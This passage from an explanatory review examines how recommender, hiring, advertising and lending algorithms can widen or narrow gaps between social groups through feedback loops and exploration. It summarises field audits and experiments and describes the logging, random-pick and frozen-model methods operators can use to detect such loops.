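| Estimated share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviews needed for 100 hires | 1,000 | 313 | 370 |

(The last row follows from the hiring rates.)

Both algorithms started with the same predictions, so the initial difference between them came entirely from the bonus. Exploration required the company to hold about 57 more interviews per 100 hires than ordinary prediction did, but still far fewer than the recruiters needed.

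The hiring rates were hard to estimate because nobody knows whether the company would have hired an applicant it never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached this selective feedback in three ways.

They began with applicants who had been interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared it with the ordinary prediction algorithm. Where the two disagreed, the company had hired 17–20% of the applicants the algorithm rated higher and only 5–8% of those the recruiter model rated higher. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters if their main contribution was to reject very weak applicants before the interview.

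The next method, inverse-probability weighting, covered all applicants and produced the rates in the table. The weights were based on how likely recruiters were to interview people with similar records. The estimates are reliable only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and decided from a largely standardised online form.

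The last method used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were much more lenient than others. This let Li and colleagues study people who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Among these people, high scores from either algorithm predicted hiring, but those who scored high on the exploring algorithm were more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those who scored high on the ordinary algorithm were less likely to be. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which supports the assumption behind the weighting.

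The algorithms did better than the recruiters under all three methods. But the evaluation used past records, and neither algorithm ever decided who got an interview, which limited what they could learn. If the exploring algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it received results for only those five, so its uncertainty about theatre graduates, and therefore their bonus, stayed high. In live use the bonuses would have shrunk faster, so 24.3% may overstate the share of Black and Hispanic applicants the algorithm would have kept selecting.

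The records also show little about the feedback loop itself. The Black and Hispanic share under the exploring algorithm did not fall over the 16 months, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm had learned much in that time. They therefore simulated a steady rise in Black applicants' chance of being hired, up to 100%. Both algorithms eventually detected the change, but the exploring one did so much sooner. When they instead simulated a decline in minority applicants' chances, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of them. Exploration makes a system respond faster to hiring outcomes, but whether the gap narrows depends on what those outcomes are.

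Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm reduced the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. Li and colleagues also gave the ordinary algorithm a quota so that its choices matched the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, and its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. The quota required about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, no matter how many strong ones applied, whereas the exploring algorithm could choose several from one batch and none from the next.

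### What the company counted as success

The reward in this study was the company's own hiring decision. The exploring algorithm can get more Black and Hispanic applicants into an interview, but the interviewers still decide who gets the job. If they underrate these applicants, the reward is biased, and extra interviews will not correct the bias. The algorithm will then eventually select fewer of these applicants as the exploration bonus shrinks.

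Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' judgements may be biased and say that their results concern the company's own standards. For a more independent measure, they looked at performance ratings and promotions, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a rating. Within this group, higher scores from either algorithm tended to go with better ratings, while stronger preference from the recruiters tended to go with worse ones. These ratings also came from managers. They covered only people whom the interviewers had accepted, so they cannot be used to estimate how many good applicants the interviewers turned down.

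### Who takes part in the experiment

An exploratory pick gives a job applicant an opportunity, but the company pays for the extra interviews and other applicants lose places. In Li and colleagues' data, Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the exploring algorithm. In other systems, any harm from exploration falls on the person who receives the exploratory pick.

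An online advertising platform, for example, has to show a new advertisement to some people before it can tell whether the advertisement is any good. Suppose it needs 100 showings in each group to recognise a bad one, and each showing reaches a different person. A third of a group of 300 people will see the bad advertisement, compared with about 3% of a group of 3,000, so the risk to each member of the smaller group is ten times as high.

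Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, gave this example and looked for the same mechanism on Google. Sweeney had earlier found that searches for typically Black names brought up more advertisements for criminal-record checks than searches for typically white names. Lambrecht and Tucker set up 865 campaigns, each tied to searches for one full name, as an employer might search for an applicant. All used the same harmless advertisement for federal government jobs.

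| After six weeks | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns still eligible to appear | 22% | 11% |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Average showings per campaign | 13 | 88 |

People clicked about equally often on both sets of advertisements, so a difference in interest does not explain the result. Whenever Google's system had enough data to score a campaign, the score was low, which usually stopped the advertisement from appearing. Individual Black names are rarer and people search for them less, so more of those campaigns still had no score. Among names with similar search volumes, the difference in eligibility between Black and white names was no longer significant.

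In Komiyama and Noda's model, a lack of data keeps minority workers out of jobs, whereas here it kept a poor advertisement running next to minority names. Both result from slow learning about a small group, but an operator who measured only exposure would find too little in the first case and too much in the second.

The Google study supports the mechanism better than the claim about individual risk. Eligibility describes what could happen in the next search, but white names had received more showings in total. Dividing the average showings by Google's rough estimates of average monthly searches gives about seven showings per thousand monthly searches for white names and three for Black names. By this crude measure, a search for a Black name was not more likely to bring up the advertisement during the six weeks.

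A smaller test by Lambrecht and Tucker shows that slow learning can also help a group. They advertised information about employment law next to searches about discrimination against various religious groups. Within a day, Google's system had shown the campaigns for "discrimination jewish" and "discrimination muslim" 18 and 20 times, given them low scores, and stopped treating them as eligible. The campaigns for nine less-searched groups, including Hindus and Protestants, had been shown at most twice and stayed eligible. People searching about the two most-searched groups were therefore the first to lose a useful advertisement. Whether exploration burdens a group depends on what the system is trying out.

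Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms pool data across groups. All 865 name campaigns used the same advertisement and drew similar click rates, so a few dozen showings in total might have been enough to judge it. Pooling would also have solved the problem in Komiyama and Noda's model, where the two groups are identical. But if a minority responds differently, the pooled estimate mostly reflects the majority. Operators have to choose between learning slowly about a small group and assuming it resembles a large one.

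### Fairness when nobody sees what rejected people would have done

Lenders face selective feedback too, and their decisions change the applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies how a lender can keep a gap small over many rounds when it learns only whether accepted borrowers repay.

A lender that measures fairness only among the applicants it accepted can miss unfairness entirely. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Everyone in the accepted sample got a loan, so that chance is 100% in every group and the measured gap is always zero, regardless of whom the lender rejected.

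The lender can instead predict whether rejected people would have repaid, but errors in these predictions distort the measurement. For the gap between two groups in the share of people able to repay,

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those people. If the lender judges group 1 correctly but rejects 70% of group 0 and overestimates their repayment by 10 percentage points, the measured gap is 7 points too small. A true gap of 7 points would look like none.

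Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, reduces this error through exploration. It penalises lending rules that make accepted and rejected applicants too different, because results from one set of people then poorly predict results for the other. It also penalises measured gaps above half the permitted size, which leaves room for errors in the predictions. The mathematical guarantee requires overlap, meaning that anyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under the lender's current or earlier rules.

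Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in a simulation based on American credit scores. The lender earned 0.2 on each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default. A borrower's score, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by one point after repayment and fell by one after default. They set 5 percentage points as the largest acceptable gap.

| Method | Gap in loans to people who would repay | Profit |
|---|---|---|
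| PPO, which only maximises profit | 38 points | 625 |
| POCAR, which measures fairness among accepted applicants | 37 points | 627 |
| POCAR, with everyone's true outcome supplied | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |

(Profit is the amount above the lender's starting fund of 1,000.)

The version of POCAR that measured fairness among accepted applicants barely changed the gap, as the theory predicts. SELLF almost closed the gap but lost about 61% of the profit. A variant that rejected everyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%, which violates the overlap condition, still kept the gap to 5 points.

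Exploration can hurt borrowers as well as the lender. In this simulation, the lender breaks even on loans with an 80% chance of repayment, and a borrower's score rises on average if the chance is above 50%. Exploratory loans to people between these two figures cost the lender money but help the borrowers. Below 50%, both lose on average, and the borrower's lower score makes the next loan harder to get. More exploration can also be less fair. When Valdrighi and colleagues gave too much weight to exploration in a test with a different fairness measure, the algorithm accepted too many people, and the final gap was the largest of all the settings they tried.

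SELLF did less well in two other simulations. In one based on bail decisions, it reduced the gap in accuracy from 9 points under PPO to 5. In one based on Brazilian school admissions, it reduced the gap in students' qualifications only from 15 points to 12, because a student's starting position mattered more than the admission decisions. All three simulations took people's initial characteristics from real data but assumed how decisions would change them. Valdrighi and colleagues add that letting an algorithm learn by making live decisions may be unacceptable where mistakes do serious harm.

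### When exploration narrows a gap

Together, these studies imply several conditions:

- The system underrates the group because it lacks data. If the groups really differ in the measured outcome, more data will confirm the difference.
- The reward measures what people actually do, without prejudice against the group.
- Everyone who might be rejected keeps some chance of being chosen, for long enough to correct a bad start.
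- An exploratory pick does not itself do harm. Otherwise the estimates may become more equal while the smaller group suffers more of the failed experiments.

The kind of result a job produces also matters. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer with one position and two workers, A and B. Each worker is either suited to the job or not, and the employer thinks A is slightly more likely to be suited, say 51% likely compared with 50% for B.

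In some jobs, such as high-stakes sales, employers learn mainly from rare successes. Suppose an employer starts with worker A, who looks slightly more promising than worker B. Each day without a success makes A look less promising. If a suited worker has a success once in 100 days on average, the estimated chance that A is suited falls to 50% after four days, and from then on the employer treats the two workers alike. A has only about a 2% chance of securing the job with a success in those four days, so the small initial advantage has almost no lasting effect.

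In other jobs, such as flying an airliner or performing routine surgery, employers learn mainly from rare failures. Every day without a failure makes A look better, so the employer keeps A and learns nothing about B. Even if an unsuited worker failed almost immediately, A would have a 51% chance of keeping the job. B would keep it only if A was unsuited and B was suited, a 24.5% chance (0.49 × 0.50). A difference of one percentage point at the start leaves B with less than half of A's expected earnings.

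Bardhi and colleagues find the same contrast when jobs produce both kinds of result, and the outcome depends on which kind arrives faster. In a larger market where employers learn from failures, the gap between groups grows as jobs become scarcer. The gap persists even if wages can adjust, because employers with few positions still hire the workers with the highest expected value first. It also persists when employers learn faster. An interview rule or a subsidy could give B a trial while A is still doing well, but an employer concerned only with its own returns has no reason to offer that trial.

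## What has been measured in systems in use

The four accounts predict different patterns in a live system. If one-sided records are the cause, a gap should grow even between groups that do not differ, and correcting for uneven data collection should shrink it. If the cause is rewards that reflect prejudice, the gap should widen as data accumulate and then stay wide. If recommendations change behaviour, the gap should widen faster in a system that engineers keep retraining than in one they leave alone. If exploration is the cause, the gap should be widest when the system is new and shrink as it learns.

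Testing these predictions requires measurements over time, but most field studies have measured unequal treatment only once, over a day or a few weeks. These studies are better at showing whether the algorithm, its users or market prices cause a gap. None of the four accounts includes prices, but advertising platforms sell each showing of an ad by auction, so prices can lead them to treat groups unequally even when they have learned nothing about those groups.

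### Why one measurement cannot show a loop

Suppose an auditor finds that 60% of the people who saw a job advertisement were men. That share may have been 60% for years, fallen from 70%, or risen from 52%. Only a rise would suggest a loop that widens the gap, and the auditor would have to repeat the measurement to detect a rise.

Even a rise could have other causes. Rival advertisers may have started to bid more to reach women, or men may have become more interested in that kind of work. To separate these causes from the loop, the platform would have to use a frozen model for a random share of its users throughout, since prices and outside trends would affect both those users and the rest.

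Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because only the platform can keep a frozen copy of its model. Barlacchi and colleagues add that platform policies and short observation periods limit live studies in general. Auditors have therefore mostly bought advertisements, as any advertiser can, and checked who receives them.

### When one group costs more to reach

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They meant it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so an algorithm that minimizes the cost per showing shows the ad to more men than women. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other large platforms.

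Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, so lack of interest does not explain the result. An algorithm can still favour men if it maximises clicks per dollar. For example, if women click 1.2 times as often but cost 1.5 times as much to reach, a dollar spent on women buys only 80% as many clicks as a dollar spent on men. A model that was no longer being updated would produce the same gap if it bid in the same auctions, and the gap would rise and fall with prices.

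In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation directly on Facebook by running identical advertisements to the same audience with daily budgets between $1 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and under 45% with the largest. Because women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them and unintentionally reaches fewer women.

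### Isolating the platform's part

Ali and colleagues measured the algorithm's own effect by running different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Prices, competing advertisers and the mix of people online then affect all the advertisements equally. If one advertisement reaches more men than another, the platform must be responding to the content.

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook for 24 hours, using five pictures for each. Facebook reports the gender of the people reached but not their race, so they built an audience from North Carolina's voter records, with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where each advertisement was shown. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black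 for taxi driver jobs.

A feedback loop could build up such differences within a day if men clicked more on lumber jobs and the algorithm responded by showing those jobs to more men. To look for this effect, Ali and colleagues checked the audiences of two other advertisements, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, every two minutes. The audiences differed sharply from the start. After six and a half hours the researchers swapped the two pictures, and within an hour the gender proportions had almost reversed, although men and women were clicking about as often as before.

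The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among ads targeted at all American users, those with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached a much more male audience than those with invisible "feminine" ones. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software was apparently classifying them itself and predicting who would be interested.

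This rules out clicks during the campaign as the main cause, but a slower loop is still possible, because the software must have learned somewhere that men like certain pictures. If it learned this from earlier users' clicks, and those clicks depended on what Facebook had shown those users, the loop would run over months or years, and a test lasting hours would record only its current result.

### Equivalent jobs and equivalent colleges

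*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, to separate gender skew in delivery from differences in qualifications. The distinction matters because a platform could attribute a skew in lumber job ads to more men than women being qualified, and American law allows employers to advertise according to genuine job requirements. One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, who are mostly men, and at the grocery service Instacart, who are more often women. Facebook's delivery differed by gender in ways that qualifications could not explain. The same method found no significant difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can sell job ads by auction without producing a skew as large as Facebook's.

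The same researchers, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, later applied the idea to race and education in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). They paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Black students made up a far larger share of students at the for-profit colleges, for example 79% at Strayer University compared with 7% at Colorado State.

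Each pair of advertisements ran on Meta's platform for 24 hours with a budget of $50 apiece. The researchers repeated every test with the locations of Black and white voters swapped, so the table gives two results for each pair.

| Colleges (for-profit and public) | Extra Black share for the for-profit college, neutral pictures | The same, with pictures like those the colleges use |
|---|---|---|
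| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

All the differences except the 2-point one were statistically significant. The neutral pictures showed a campus or a logo. The others showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one, as most of the colleges' own advertisements did. Part of the larger gap therefore comes from the advertisers' choice of picture. Imana and colleagues describe the skew as "amplified", but they compare two kinds of advertisement, not one system at two points in time.

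Greater exposure can itself be harmful. In a further test, the researchers advertised colleges that the US government lists as having been sued or fined over deceptive marketing. The audience reached by an advertisement for one of them, DeVry University, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the matching Colorado State advertisement. Meta's system for evening out the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements does not cover education.

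These results are consistent with a feedback loop between society and the algorithm. For-profit colleges have long aimed their marketing at minorities, so more Black users have interacted with them. An algorithm trained on those interactions would show the colleges to more Black users, some of whom would enrol and generate more data of the same kind. The audit measured who was shown the advertisements, but not whether the advertisements changed who enrolled or whether later models became more skewed as a result.

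### Recommendations on job sites

Zhang and Kuhn (2024), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created male and female profiles that were otherwise identical on China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to the female profiles paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience than those recommended to the male profiles. Their descriptions also contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically feminine language, such as requests for patience or beauty.

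Most of the gap came from matching the text of vacancies with the gender declared in the profile. The workers' own actions and recruiters' responses to their profiles contributed relatively little. This is evidence against a fast feedback loop, because a loop would work through data on these actions and responses. But the profiles were new, so the audit is weaker evidence about workers whose clicks and applications have shaped their recommendations for years.

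Hiring tools increasingly use language models, which can reproduce stereotypes before any employer has supplied feedback. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) reports that several openly available models, tested on 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal, recommended men more often for construction work and women more often for personal care. The test covered only the models' recommendations; no employer acted on them, and the models were not retrained afterwards.

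### How skewed results change people's judgements

A loop that runs through people also requires them to respond to what they see. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. The share of men was higher in countries with more gender inequality, with a correlation of 0.47. A second round three months later, covering 52 countries, gave a correlation of 0.50.

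A correlation cannot show whether the pictures affect society, so Vlasceanu and Amodio ran experiments in which they showed 130 Americans search results for four little-known trades, such as peruker (wig maker). The pictures were 90% men for some trades, as in the results for "person" in Hungary or Turkey, and evenly split for others, as in Iceland or Finland. Participants then said whether a typical member of the trade was more likely to be a man or a woman. They chose a woman 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male pictures and 58% of the time after the balanced ones. They were also more likely to pick the female applicant for a job after seeing balanced pictures.

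One viewing was therefore enough to affect a hiring choice made moments later. Vlasceanu and Amodio used obscure trades to avoid people's existing ideas about who does a job, so the effect may be smaller for nurses or engineers, about whom those ideas are firm. They did not feed the hiring choices back into a search engine, so the experiments cover only the half of the loop from the results to the person.

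Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a longer chain:

1. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers said "more sad" for 65% of new groups.
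3. Fifty other people gave their own answer to each group and then saw the network's. At the start they said "more sad" about half the time, and by the end 61% of the time.

The figures in the last step are for the answers people gave before they saw the network's response to that group, so people had learned the network's bias and were applying it themselves.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, its output was "more sad" every time. Taori and Hashimoto's model labelled every health worker a nurse for the same reason.

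Glickman and Sharot also varied whose answers people saw and whose they believed they were seeing:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | Network | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

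The network's stronger bias and people's trust in it both contributed. In a related task with moving dots, participants thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their answers equally. Asking users is therefore a poor way to measure whether a system has affected them. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so learning from a system can also improve human judgement.

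To test a product in real use, the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing such images. The share choosing a white man rose from 32% to 38%, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns, it went from 28% to 27%.

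Neither part of the study completed the feedback loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's more biased answers or train Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices. They also did not establish how long the effect lasts.

### A field experiment that went against the simulations

The largest randomised test of a related question, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), found neither of the effects that simulations predicted from retraining. Chaney and colleagues' simulation predicted that people's choices would become more alike, and Mansoury and colleagues' simulation predicted that retraining would favour popular items. The 2020 study covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, half of them saw ten podcasts that a neural network had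 chosen based on their music listening. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

| Outcome | Effect of personal recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per user | 28.9% higher |
| Variety of categories for each listener | 11.5% lower |
| Differences between listeners | 6.0% higher |
| Concentration of plays on popular podcasts (Gini coefficient) | 0.64 instead of 0.69 |

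With personal recommendations, individuals listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but their listening became less alike, and the most popular podcasts lost some of their share. The drop in individual variety was measured only among people who played at least one podcast, and the recommendations also affected who did so. Holtz and colleagues estimate that variety fell even among people who would have listened with or without the recommendations.

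The experiment by Holtz and colleagues contradicts the idea that recommenders always make everyone consume the same things. It is a weaker test of the effects of retraining, because Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the two weeks. People in the comparison group received the same popular podcasts as everyone else of their age, gender and country, so personal recommendations were almost bound to make people differ more. Chaney and colleagues, by contrast, compared their algorithms with ideal recommendations.

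The results bear more directly on taste drift. During the test, people who got personalized recommendations also played 10.5% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search. If their tastes had changed lastingly, this difference should have continued after the test, but it shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. Two weeks may be too short for tastes to change. Spotify also showed far fewer podcast recommendations after the test and later gave everyone the personalized version, which made a lasting difference harder to detect.

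### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

The best field evidence that users' responses change later recommendations comes from a campaign to discourage late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*). Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

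Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. In the treatment group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Their explanation is that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it seldom showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign made the platform show them one, users responded, and the algorithm began to recommend more videos of that kind. This is selective feedback on a live platform, followed by the kind of correction that exploration is expected to produce. Users slept less as a result, so correcting an estimate is not always good for them.

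The experiment had no frozen model for comparison, so some of the lasting effect could have come from users who developed a new interest in celebrities and looked for them. Luo and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing changes in the categories of video that users were shown. The effect is also surprisingly large. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole increase in time on the app came from these additional people, each spent extra time equal to about 13% of an average user's total, after one video of less than thirty seconds.

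A second recent experiment, on access to work, took place on Timee, a Japanese platform for single shifts. Workers save the kinds of job they like and are notified when an employer posts a shift. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Ozeki and Noda (2026) explain that attention became concentrated on popular jobs with few openings when workers were recommended whatever they were most likely to save. They designed a system that directs exposure towards employers who are actively posting shifts and have places to fill, and tested it by assigning whole prefectures at random. The system increased the number of shifts filled and reduced the number of jobs that got little exposure.

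Randomising by prefecture also keeps workers and jobs under the two systems largely apart, whereas the Los Angeles policing trial mixed results from both of its systems in the same records. Neither the Chinese nor the Japanese experiment was designed to compare social groups, but both show that platforms can run the kind of test needed.

### Which links have been shown

A loop that widens a gap between social groups is a chain of several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

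| Step | Strongest evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm shows different groups different things | Paired advertisements (Ali and colleagues; Imana and colleagues) | Live platforms |
| Prices alone can create a gap | Tests with different budgets (Ali and colleagues) | Live platform |
| People's ratings undervalue a group | A home-repair company's change of rating scale | Live platform, supported by experiments |
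| Skewed results change people's judgements | Pictures and faces (Vlasceanu and Amodio; Glickman and Sharot) | Online experiments, measured at once |
| Users' responses change later recommendations | The sleep campaign (Luo and colleagues) | Live platform, without a comparison of social groups |
| Retraining widens a gap between groups | Policing and music recommendations | Simulations and proofs |
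| Exploration narrows a gap between groups | One company's hiring records | Past records and simulations |

The evidence is weakest for retraining, the step that defines amplification. Evidence for the other steps can't make up for this, because a chain of real effects can still add up to very little. Suppose people who see the system's output move a fraction a of the way towards it, and the next model exaggerates their movement by a factor b. Each round then multiplies the extra bias by a × b. If a × b is below 1, the additions shrink and the total bias settles at 1/(1 − a × b) times the original. If it is above 1, the bias grows until it reaches a natural limit, such as 100%.

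In the experiment with faces, the network multiplied the original human bias by about five, and people then moved about three quarters of the way towards the network. The product of these two numbers is almost 4, so retraining on the new answers would probably have made the bias much worse. With Stable Diffusion, people moved only about a ninth of the way towards the images after a short viewing. If the next model learned only from people who had seen the images, it would have to exaggerate their shift more than ninefold for the bias to keep growing. Real training data also come from people who have not seen them, so it would have to exaggerate the shift even more.

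## What a system must record so that a loop can be detected

An ordinary log lists what a system showed, to whom, and how people responded. An operator can use it to measure a gap between groups, but not to explain the gap. Suppose a website shows each visitor one profile, from either group A or group B, and has these totals after 100,000 visits:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 98,000 | 2,000 |
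| Clicks | 5,390 | 100 |

B has 1.8% of the clicks. Visitors may really be less interested in B, or they may be prejudiced. The system may also have nearly stopped showing B after a few unlucky results, or months of seeing mostly A may have changed what visitors click on. Any of these could produce the same totals.

Outside events also make loops harder to detect. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline. To tell these apart, engineers need a dated record of campaigns, data changes and model versions, but they often leave this information in chat messages and personal notes.

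An operator can test the competing explanations if the system logs the probability it gave each pick (the propensity), makes a small share of picks at random, serves some users with a frozen model, and records an outcome that does not depend on the reward.

### Logging the propensity

The system has to save each propensity when it makes the pick, because the next update will change it. This is easy with epsilon-greedy, whose propensities follow directly from epsilon. For Thompson sampling, the operator can estimate them by repeating the random draw many times and counting how often each option wins. Greedy and UCB need some added randomness, because otherwise every option but one has a propensity of zero.

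With the propensities saved, an operator can estimate how B would have done if the system had shown it on every visit:

estimated click rate of B = (1/T) × the sum, over visits where the system showed B, of result/propensity

Here T is the total number of visits, and the result is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The same inverse-probability weighting corrects police records in the urn model. In the example, B's propensity was 0.02 throughout, so each click on B counts as 1/0.02, or 50. B's 100 clicks become 5,000, or 5.0% of the 100,000 visits. A's 5,390 clicks, divided by its propensity of 0.98, become 5,500, or 5.5%.

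The gap of half a percentage point is about one standard error, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from B having been shown only 2,000 times. B's true click rate could plausibly be from 1.5 points below A's to 0.5 points above it, so the 98-to-2 split may not reflect any real difference between them.

When the propensity never changes, dividing clicks by showings gives the same answer. The weights matter when it does change. Suppose visitors click twice as often in the second half of a period, perhaps because of a holiday, and are equally interested in both groups throughout. Meanwhile, the system has cut back on B:

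| | First 50,000 visits | Next 50,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate, both groups | 4% | 8% |
| Propensity of B | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Clicks on B | 200 of 5,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Clicks on A | 1,800 of 45,000 | 3,920 of 49,000 |

Dividing total clicks by total showings gives 4.7% for B and 6.1% for A. With the weights, both rates are 6%. The apparent difference arose entirely because the system showed B mostly when few people were clicking.

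Bad luck can distort a simple average too. Suppose B's true click rate is 50%, and the system shows B once and again only if it gets a click. B's average will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an expected average of 37.5%. Weighting removes this error if a failure lowers B's propensity without reducing it to zero.

Propensity logs therefore let operators test directly for one-sided records. If exposure differs widely but the weighted click rates are about equal, reward does not justify the difference in exposure. The logs also show who received the exploratory picks. Operators who did not save propensities have to estimate them afterwards, as Li and colleagues did for the recruiters in their hiring study.

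The main weakness is noise, because a loop that shows B less often also leaves less evidence that B should be shown more. If B's propensity fell from 2% to 0.1%, the standard error of its estimated click rate over 100,000 visits would rise from 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

### A small share of random picks

To prevent this, an operator can guarantee every option a minimum number of showings:

1. Assign a random 1% of visits to a separate slice.
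2. On those visits, ignore the model's predictions and pick among all eligible options with equal probability.
3. Mark these visits in the log.
4. Calculate each group's results from the slice alone and compare them with the results from ordinary traffic.

If an earlier filter has removed most of group B, random picks from the options that remain eligible will not reveal the problem. The random draw therefore has to come before any filter that might be at fault.

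The random slice of traffic also has to be large enough to detect a difference between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between click rates of 5.0% and 5.5% at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 31,000 random showings of each group. If the slice is 1% of traffic, that takes 6.2 million visits. A site with a million visits a day would collect enough data within a week, losing about 160 clicks, but an employer with a few thousand applicants a year would never collect enough.

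Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest disparity that can be detected with a group's sample size. For disparities smaller than this, the lack of a significant gap is not evidence of equal treatment. Ferrara also found that fixed thresholds often flag random noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

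Random picks test for one-sided records more reliably than weighting does, because the system cannot leave B with too little data within the slice. They also provide a fair test of exploration. If it is working, the model's errors for B on these visits should shrink over time. But visitors in the slice have the same prejudices as everyone else, and their behavior there still reflects any change in their habits from using the live system the rest of the time.

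### A frozen model beside the live one

Neither method shows whether retraining is widening the gap. For that, an operator needs a frozen model that serves real users over the same period:

1. At launch, save a complete copy of the system, including the code that prepares its data and any rules that reorder its results.
2. Assign a random share of users to the copy, and keep them there.
3. Train the live model only on the behaviour of its own users.
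4. Measure the gap under both models at launch and at regular intervals.

The operator has to assign each user to either the frozen or the live model for all visits, because people who use both will carry habits from one to the other. An easier version has the frozen model rank items for the live system's users without showing them the results. The operator can then see how retraining has changed the rankings, but not how people would have behaved if shown the frozen model's.

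A frozen model goes out of date. On a job site, for example, it has no data on employers who joined after launch, and the gap between what it shows men and women may change for that reason alone. To address this, engineers can add a third model and retrain it on schedule, but only on random picks shown to its own users. Suppose that after a year, men see more well-paid vacancies than women by 5 percentage points under the live model, 4 under the frozen one and 3 under the third. The loop's estimated effect is one point if the live model is compared with the frozen one, and two if it is compared with the third. The third model has far less data, so its predictions may be worse, but the operator gets a range instead of a single figure from one imperfect comparison.

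Comparing the live model's gap with the frozen model's is the most direct test of whether retraining on changed behaviour widens a gap, because it measures amplification in the strict sense. But it does not identify the cause. A fixed penalty in customers' ratings could also make the live model's gap grow relative to the frozen model's, and so could a chance run of poor outcomes in a one-sided record. The operator needs the other three kinds of data to tell these causes apart.

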